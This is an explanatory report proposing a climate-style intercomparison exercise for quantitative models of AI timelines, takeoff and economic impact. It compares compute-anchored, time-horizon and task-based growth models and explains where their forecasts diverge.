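# Designing an intercomparison exercise for models of AI timelines, takeoff and economic impact

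## What is a model intercomparison exercise, and why hold one for AI forecasts?

A model intercomparison exercise is a study in which several teams run their own models under one written protocol and report the same outputs. Climate scientists have worked this way since the late 1980s. Several research groups now build quantitative models of when AI will be able to do most coding or most AI research, how fast progress would go after that, and how it would affect the economy. Their answers differ by decades. Readers can't easily tell from the publications how much of the difference comes from the inputs, the equations, or the questions each group asked. Running the models under one protocol is one way to find out.

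The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), the best-known exercise of this kind, includes a simple experiment. Each team first runs its model with the climate as it was before industrialization, then starts a second run from a point in this control run. In the second run, the team abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and changes nothing else. CMIP's *Experiment Setup and Forcings Guidance* requires the second run to cover at least 300 simulated years but lets the team choose where to start it. All the teams report the same variables in the same format. The scenario is unrealistic, but every model gets the same imposed change (a "forcing"), so if one warms twice as much as another, the reason must lie in the models themselves.

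The *protocol* is the exercise's written rules, which set its scenarios, inputs, outputs, formats and deadlines. A *scenario* is one set of conditions that every model runs through, such as the quadrupling. The *convener* is the body that writes the protocol, collects the results and publishes the comparison. In a *native run*, a team uses its own preferred inputs and parameters. In a *harmonized run*, the team's model uses the inputs set by the protocol. A *harmonized input* is any value or time path that all the models must share.

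Suppose, to invent a case, that one AI model gives 2030 for some milestone and another gives 2045, both in native runs. The two teams then rerun their models on the same path of future computing power and get 2033 and 2037. The gap has shrunk from fifteen years to four, so most of it came from what the teams had assumed about computing power. Had it stayed at fifteen, the search would have to move elsewhere. (A different shared path might have closed the gap by more or less, which is a reason to try several.)

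Only some quantities can serve as harmonized inputs, because the same quantity can be *exogenous* (supplied from outside) in one model and *endogenous* (computed by the model) in another. Early climate exercises used models of the atmosphere alone, and the teams supplied observed sea-surface temperatures. Later models also simulated the ocean and computed those temperatures, so a convener could no longer prescribe them without switching off part of the model. Investment presents the same difficulty in AI models, since some take it as given and others compute it.

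A *structural assumption* is a choice about a model's equations rather than the numbers put into them. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) multiplies AI's contribution to productivity growth by A^(−β), where A is the current level of productivity. When β is above zero, each further gain is harder to get than the last. Including this factor is a structural assumption, while setting β to 0.5 or 1 is a choice of numbers. A model without the factor will respond differently to the same inputs.

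### How climate science came to compare its models

Weather forecasters were comparing their models in the 1970s, and climate modellers began doing so piecemeal in the 1980s. One early comparison covered radiation codes, the parts of a climate model that compute how heat passes through the air. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a history of the project by people who helped run it, reports that the codes differed by something like 30 to 70 watts per square metre even under a cloudless sky. Doubling carbon dioxide, by comparison, alters the planet's energy balance by about 4 watts per square metre. The exercise could not show which code was right, but it led to a recommendation that modellers check the codes against observations, and then to a field experiment to collect those observations.

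In the next comparison, the organizers imposed the same change in sea-surface temperature on 19 atmospheric models. Cess and colleagues (1990), in *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes*, found a roughly threefold spread in one measure of how sensitive the models' climates were. They traced most of it to clouds, which change as the surface warms and so increase or reduce the warming. Modellers had known for years that their projections differed, and from this comparison they learned which part of the models to work on.

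Larger and more regular exercises followed. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project began in 1990 with a single experiment, in which each group simulated the decade 1979–88 using observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice and the same values for sunlight and carbon dioxide. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, record that 31 modelling groups, almost the whole field, had taken part by 1995. Twenty-six subprojects then tried to explain why the models' results differed. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) began in 1996 to do the same for models that include an ocean. Its third phase, in the mid-2000s, put the output online for anyone to analyse, and by 2020 its sixth phase had grown to 322 experiments. Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data*, describe CMIP's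 beginnings as a research activity among a small number of modelling centres, and an exercise for AI forecasts would have to begin in about the same way.

According to Durack and colleagues, modelling groups that joined the intercomparison had to follow the common experimental design and open their output to outside scrutiny. The second requirement may have mattered as much as the first. Until then, the groups and their close collaborators had mostly analysed their own results.

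Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that free access to the output also opened a gap between the people who build the models and the people who use them, many of whom treat the models as black boxes and so produce analyses that do little to improve them. They also complain that CMIP has favoured the largest and most elaborate models over simpler ones, and that its fifth phase took so much computing and staff time that it delayed other research. The black-box complaint applies to AI forecasting too, because people can easily quote a published table of dates without knowing what produced them. The complaint about computing applies less, since at least one well-known AI forecasting model runs on a web page with adjustable settings.

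Intercomparison is routine for integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, as well as for climate models. Climate models rest on physics, but integrated assessment models also include many guesses about human behaviour. AI forecasts similarly depend on guesses about research, investment and behaviour. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (2025) says in its abstract that most of the scenarios in the database of the UN's climate panel come from integrated assessment models and intercomparison exercises.

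### Why the published AI forecasts do not line up

AI forecasting models fall roughly into three kinds. Compute-anchored models estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of a given ability and project when developers will be able to afford it. Task-horizon models extrapolate the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Economic growth models start from the work that AI can take over and calculate the effect on economic output.

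Two forecasts based on computing requirements show why AI timelines are hard to compare. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, gave a median of about 2050, and the Direct Approach model from the research group Epoch AI gave about 2033 as of March 2026. Both figures are taken from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The first forecast takes its computing requirement from biology, and the second from the way AI performance has improved with scale. Some of the seventeen-year gap, however, comes from the age of the inputs. The forecasts are almost six years apart, and Cotra's own median had moved to around 2040 by 2022 on news of faster progress. It is also unclear what event is being forecast, because the RAND review describes Cotra's 2050 as a date for artificial general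 intelligence (AGI) in one chapter and for "transformative AI" in its appendix. AGI there means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance of "superhuman coders" by 2027. This milestone is narrower, so the earlier date doesn't contradict the later ones. The forecast is also conditional on no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or companies, and no serious break in supply chains. Lifland and Jurkovic replaced the model in December 2025. Plotting 2027, 2033 and 2050 on one axis would mix forecasts of three different things.

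The wording of the target can matter more than any of this. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. These dates come from a survey rather than a model, but they give an idea of how much the choice of definition can change a forecast.

Growth forecasts also come in different units. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 1.25% as the midpoint of economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates of AI's total boost to GDP over ten years, or about 0.12% a year. In another of the paper's scenarios, annual growth rises from about 2% to 18%, a rate at which an economy grows more than fivefold in ten years. A further scenario draws on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks 30% annual growth is possible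 by the end of the decade. These forecasts are far apart, but the figures need converting before the difference can be measured, because Acemoglu's is an addition to the growth that would have happened anyway, while the 18% is the whole growth rate.

Other estimates concern productivity. The bank Goldman Sachs put the gain at 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth, a figure that *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* lists in a table together with estimates in other measures. Many growth models work instead with *total factor productivity* (TFP), output per unit of combined labour and capital. The usual accounting formula links the two:

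growth of output per worker = TFP growth + α × growth of capital per worker

Here α is capital's share of income, about one third. If firms add no capital per worker, 1.5 points of labour productivity growth corresponds to 1.5 points of TFP growth. If they invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output, it corresponds to 1 point. The conversion therefore requires an assumption about investment, which a headline figure does not include.

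### What the RAND review found

In their review, Sarma and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI to definitions. People with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. According to the review, compute-based forecasting has few independent models and few modellers. Single teams or individuals produce most of the influential work, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Critics did examine the central assumptions of *Biological Anchors*, and the review cites a blog analysis that fed newer trend data into compute-based models and got dates around 2030. But Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the routine checking that climate modelling has.

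They make four proposals under the heading of adversarial validation:

- Independent researchers should replicate *Biological Anchors* and similar models and find out which parameters move the dates most.
- Other teams should build competing models with different structural assumptions, to show whether agreement among the present ones reflects evidence or a shared blind spot.
- "Red teams" should try to break the leading forecasts by constructing circumstances in which they fail.
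- Someone should document the assumptions of the leading models side by side.

The last proposal implies that no such record existed when they wrote, although they do not list its absence among their findings. It is also the proposal closest to an intercomparison exercise, but a table of assumptions shows less than an exercise would. The table might show that two models differ in eight places, but somebody has to run the models to find out whether one of those differences accounts for nearly all of the gap between their results.

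The review discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, with human researchers directing, reviewing and correcting. It also reports that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist, and that each coauthor then checked every reference. Such checks catch false citations but are less likely to catch a replication that the drafts never mentioned, and an omission like that could make the claim that "nobody has systematically replicated this" wrong. The review also says that it is not systematic, and the field publishes largely on blogs and forums. The finding is plausible, but it depends on what a small team and its software happened to find.

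Two short searches in early December 2026, one of the web and one of preprints, found no existing or announced exercise in which several teams run models of AI timelines, takeoff or economic impact under a common protocol. Neither search covered news reports, so they could have missed a recent announcement. The nearest match was an exercise with a similar name for AI models that simulate weather and climate, rather than models that forecast AI. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) sets its common experiment, output format and training constraints, and Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*, lists NVIDIA and Google Research among the participants.

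### What an exercise could and could not achieve

The most useful thing an exercise could do is trace a wide spread in results to one part of the models, as Cess and colleagues did with clouds. For AI, that part might be how quickly research gets harder, how well AI labour substitutes for scarce computing power, or a factor that nobody has debated yet.

The exercise could also uncover plain mistakes. A team that must run its model on somebody else's inputs, and report quantities it hadn't planned to, will sometimes discover that the model gives absurd results outside its usual range. The exercise could also rank inputs by how much they affect the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to some parameters move the *Biological Anchors* date by decades, but that result covers only one model. If the same input moved the date in every model, it would be a good candidate for better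 measurement.

The comparison could not show that any model was right. If two models take the same inputs but put the same milestone ten years apart, at least one of them has the process wrong. We learn much less from agreement. Six years after the threefold spread was reported, Cess and Zhang wrote in *Cloud feedback in atmospheric general circulation models* that the models had drawn much closer on the net effect of clouds, though the components of that effect still differed substantially from model to model.

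Climate modellers could compare their simulations of 1979–88 with observations of the atmosphere. AI forecasters can check their models against some trends, and some old predictions of human-level AI have already failed. But AGI had not arrived when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so there was no arrival date to score the open forecasts against. If five timeline models given the same inputs all gave 2032, their agreement would show only that those inputs lead to 2032 under five sets of equations.

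## How do models of AI timelines and takeoff reach their dates?

A timeline model projects how capable AI will be in each future year and sets the level of capability at which AI passes some milestone, such as being able to do all of a company's coding. The model's date is the year in which the projection reaches that level. Modellers disagree about what to project, where to set the level, and how much AI will speed up AI research. The newer models build heavily on the older ones, so the oldest is the easiest place to start.

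### Biological anchors and the full takeoff model

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) takes its level from the human brain. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI to match one, counting in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and supposing that developers went on using the algorithms of 2020. The estimate is a wide probability distribution, and it leaves some probability that no amount would be enough. Developers reach the milestone in the first year when

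spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ training requirement

The left-hand side is *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. All three factors are exogenous. Hardware and algorithms improve at steady exponential rates, regardless of what AI can do by then. The median date is about 2050.

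When effective compute grows exponentially, a huge error in the compute requirement may shift the forecast date only a little. A requirement that is 100,000 times too high delays the date by five years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by twenty years if it grows tenfold every four years. Two modellers who disagree about the requirement will therefore disagree less about the date if they both expect fast growth.

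Tom Davidson's full takeoff model (2023) keeps Cotra's comparison but makes progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending, with diminishing returns because good ideas get harder to find. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. As effective compute grows across this gap, AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback cut the time needed to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5.

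Davidson's model gives a speed as well as a date. *Takeoff* usually means the period of AI progress after AI can do most AI research, and the speed of that progress. Davidson measures it from an earlier point, when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, to the point when it could do 100%. With a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, and assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50%. With a requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the chance rose to 70%, because developers who reach the 20% mark early can still expand their training runs quickly. Measuring from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks, rather than all cognitive tasks in the economy, lowered the chance to 30%.

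Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his model gave AGI in 2040 with its original settings, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. So the age of the inputs alone can account for about ten years of difference between two published dates. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI that sets its requirement in the same way, gives 2034.

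Brain-based forecasting is older than Cotra's report. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the method's record surprisingly good. That seems fair for Kurzweil and Legg, but Moravec's first date passed without AGI.

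### METR's time-horizon trend

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate measured performance instead of starting from comparisons with the human brain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each AI, relating its chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is shorter.

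From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing the news site The Information: the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

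The simplest forecast continues the line:

horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m / doubling time in months)

Extending the horizon from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year is a factor of 50, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months and ends in mid-2028. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it ends in early 2030. To turn either date into a forecast of automated coding, modelers have to judge separately which horizon is long enough, because the trend doesn't determine that.

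Extrapolating the line also means assuming that compute, researchers and data will keep growing as they have, that AI's help with research won't change the pace, and that each doubling will be as hard as the last. It also means assuming that METR's tasks are a good guide to real work, which Naam (2026) disputes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single capability score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks), with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

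If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by only about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which matters more because the delay keeps growing if real-work horizons double more slowly than benchmark horizons.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure. On the task collection that METR used before the November update, estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings. The new collection includes much longer tasks, which should make these estimates more reliable.

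AI time horizons have grown faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026 she forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, and by November the measured horizon was around her 80th percentile.

### What happens to the trend if compute slows

The horizon grew exponentially while spending on computing did the same. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to one if the other slowed. They start from two equations:

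Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon is an unspecified function F of effective compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and β > 0 makes each further percentage gain in efficiency harder to get.

From the second equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

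growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Let s be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, then

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

The horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so s must have been constant too. If s stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

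If s is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to about 95% when they corrected for how efficiently developers had trained each model. The line flattened somewhat at the upper end. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems right given that they tested only two families.

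One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which roughly follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down. Under this forecast, AI systems reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after spending slows.

The horizon has since grown faster than both of those dates implied. A working month is about 167 hours, two doublings from a working week, so at the November pace the horizon would reach it in mid-2027. Strict proportionality would still hold only if the growth rate of compute had nearly doubled as well. Some of the apparent speedup may only reflect METR's revised task collections, since an earlier revision also made the trend look faster.

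The derivation rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without any more compute. It does so by assumption: in the second equation only experimental compute produces progress, so a million automated researchers would add nothing. (In an appendix Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and get the same result if their number grows as fast as compute.)

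*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that all progress comes from human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers. A shortage of experiments never limits progress in this model. With compute and the number of humans fixed, acceleration sustains itself only if both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the research that each unit of compute yields on those tasks rise fast enough. Each condition requires a rate of return above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the yield (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations.

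Whitfill et al. and Tadepalli disagree about a structural assumption, so they could use the same compute figures and still reach different conclusions about whether progress can run away.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released its current model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The group feeds in paths for compute and human labour, and the model computes how fast software improves and how much of the research AI can do, each of which affects the other. The group runs the model thousands of times with parameter values drawn from its own probability distributions. Only some of those values come from data, and the rest are what *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls "intuitive guesses".

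The first stage, automating coding, ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. In the original version, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon against effective compute rather than calendar time, then estimated how much effective compute an AC requires by guessing what time horizon it would have. Slower growth in chips or staff delays the AC's arrival, while AI's help with research brings it forward.

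The *doubling difficulty growth factor* has an outsized effect here. This parameter sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily and that the next doubling takes four months. With a factor of 1, ten doublings take 40 months. With 1.1 they take 64 months, and with 0.9 they take 26. At 0.9, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by then.

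The AI Futures Project expects something like this because, if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which an ordinary exponential never does. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa objects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor, and says that changing the factor can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Researchers will not be able to settle this from the data soon, because over three doublings, factors of 0.9 and 1 differ by about one month, far less than the measurement error.

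In August 2026 the group largely accepted the point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting the requirement. The first uses coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding. The forecasters enter today's uplift and how fast it is rising, and the model calculates the capability at which AI could do the whole range of coding tasks alone. A three-parameter shortcut gives similar dates. The second extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, to a level that the forecasters think an AC would bring. The model's forecast is now a mixture of the three methods, with the most weight on uplift.

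Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that all three gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person picked the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views, and that one of them, Eli Lifland, saw the shortcut's results before choosing the uplift parameters.

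*Automating research taste.* Besides coding, AI research involves choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The model represents this "research taste" as a separate skill. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of the research and whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The length of the stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when the AC arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows a company's research once coding labour is abundant.

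The model then simulates takeoff, in which AI improves itself. Two later milestones are top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. More coding labour hardly helps by this stage, because experiments need compute. Progress can still accelerate if better research taste gets more out of each experiment faster than new ideas get harder to find. If the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster, the acceleration fades and AI needs more compute to improve further.

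With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, the step from AC to ASI took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. The August version reflects that a company must train a new model before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

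### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the AC. Its December 2025 model gave dates three to five years later. The group attributes most of the shift to a change in the model's structure (better equations for how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding) and less to new evidence.

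The dates then came back. The table gives each forecaster's median for the AC, with judgement applied on top of the model's output.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Adjustments based on judgement can be large. In December 2025 the model gave a date of late 2030 with Lifland's parameters, and Lifland added about a year and a half to account for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

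The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. Both forecasters lowered their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

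The August figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Since August, the forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had not settled whether to make this assumption, and some members were already assuming no slowdown. The forecasters also differ widely for people who share a model. Their August medians are 26 months apart, and their 90th percentiles are April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

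In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to that much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the August settings.

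They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the SAR. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Since the SAR comes after the AC, Lifland and Halstead must now expect the AC well before their August medians. The filtered result depends heavily on METR's one estimate, and it uses a small share of the simulations from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

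Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they have moved too far. METR's finding concerns AI research. People who expect long timelines often accept that AI will automate that research but doubt that it will quickly master everything else, since data from other fields may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic expanded its experimental compute faster than usual, as a company with more productive researchers would want to. Doubling the growth of experimental compute would make progress about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

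The last objection is that the reported uplift from AI is implausibly high. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Answers to a more careful question at OpenAI imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. METR had treated the polls as very loose evidence, so this objection doesn't overturn its estimate, but it weakens the case for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The objection about experimental compute is more serious for the forecasts, because the 1.7 figure depends on how METR divided the acceleration between AI and other causes.

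### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight, in about 15 hours, to see whether the main result would survive. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ( v · [log(C · S) − log E] )

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. E here is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

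The first equation gives the speed of software progress. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people work only on the remaining 1 − f and finish them 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With half of the tasks automated that factor is 2, and with 99% it is 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β makes further improvements harder. The second equation gives f at each level of effective compute. Better software raises f, which frees people to work on the remaining tasks and so improves the software faster.

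| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5× a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α/(α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, diminishing returns | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute C | 2.6× a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2× a year in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058 |

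Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses". The median date for 99% automation is 2032. (Kwa's summary has late 2032 and the list of observations further down has mid-2032.)

A hand calculation puts 99% automation in September 2031, about a year before Kwa's median. With f and 1/v at the middle of their ranges, 0.375 and 2.85, automation reaches 99% once effective compute has grown by a factor of about two million. In January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, that growth takes five years and eight months. The full model also includes automation speeding up research, which brings the date forward, and diminishing returns and a slowdown in compute and hiring after 2029, which push it back. These effects seem nearly to cancel. With 1/v at 1.5, the hand calculation gives the end of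 2028, and with 1/v at 4.2, the spring of 2034.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis likewise finds that 1/v and β matter most. Labour's share matters little, because labour (with AI's help) and compute are both growing fast. The model gives a date after 2036 only if both 1/v and β are high.

Compared with the AI Futures Model, Kwa drops or simplifies seven things:

- The time horizon is gone, and with it the doubling difficulty growth factor. Software efficiency enters directly.
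- Capability can't grow superexponentially unless the inputs do.
- Research taste is not a separate skill, which saves about six parameters. The model therefore can't forecast takeoff.
- AI never automates 100% of the work. In the original, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so that it passes 100% at a definite point.
- Extra effort on one task can't make up at all for too little on another. The original allows a little of this.
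- Automated tasks never hold up the rest. In the original, AI starts out only somewhat faster than people at the tasks it has taken over.
- Unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. In the original it would not.

Kwa chose conservative assumptions about superexponential growth, full automation and substitution between tasks, but the assumption of unlimited compute makes the date earlier. After trying variations of the model, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down. All the variations came from one family of models, however, so the conclusion may not hold for a model built differently. It is also nearly impossible to test the equations against past data, because AI did too little AI research before 2025 for the data to show the effect that matters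 most.

### Inputs, outputs and dates compared

The models have very different inputs. A convener could use the same compute path in the models from Whitfill and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and Kwa. METR's trend doesn't take a compute path as an input, and Davidson's model generates much of its own. In the table, "exogenous" covers time paths and thresholds but excludes most fixed parameters.

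| Model | Exogenous | Endogenous | Reported date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | training requirement, spending, hardware price, algorithmic progress | effective compute | AGI: median about 2050 |
| Full takeoff model (2023) | training requirement, gap between 20% and 100% automation | hardware and software progress, share of tasks automated, part of the growth in spending | AGI: 2040 as published; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
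| METR's trend (November 2026) | current horizon, doubling time | none; the horizon follows the calendar | no milestone; working-year tasks in mid-2028 if the trend continues |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | compute path | algorithmic efficiency, time horizon | one-month tasks at 50% success: 2033, or 2029 without a compute slowdown |
| AI Futures Model (2026) | compute and human labour paths | software efficiency, coding automation, research taste, takeoff speed | AC: November 2027 to January 2030 (August medians); SAR: probably 2027 (November, from several methods) |
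| Kwa (2026) | compute and human labour paths | software efficiency, fraction of research automated | 99% automation of AI research: median 2032 |

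## How do economic models turn AI progress into growth?

Timeline models forecast when AI will be able to do some kind of work, and economic models estimate how that affects growth. Most recent economic models are *task-based*, meaning they treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's call, some of which AI makes cheaper. Although these models share much of their arithmetic, their results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra annual growth to growth that accelerates without limit.

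### Acemoglu's calculation

Hulten's theorem (1978) states that a small cost saving on one task raises economy-wide productivity by the saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. If a task accounts for 1% of spending and becomes 20% cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by 0.2%.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate applies the theorem to AI. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, writes it as a product of four fractions:

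TFP gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth giving to AI × labour's share of income × saving per task

The inputs, as Adhikari rounds them, are:

- AI can do tasks that account for 18 to 19% of all wages.
- At current wages and prices, about one in four of those tasks is worth giving to AI.
- Labour receives about 65% of income.
- AI saves 27% of the time a task takes. This is the average from two experiments, in which writers finished about 40% faster and call-centre workers resolved 14% more problems an hour.

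Multiplying the first two fractions gives about 4.6% of the wage bill, and multiplying by the third converts that to 3% of the economy's income. Saving 27% of that 3% gives a gain of 0.8%. Adhikari reports Acemoglu's result as 0.62% over ten years, or 0.06 percentage points a year, so at least one of the rounded inputs is probably higher than Acemoglu's own.

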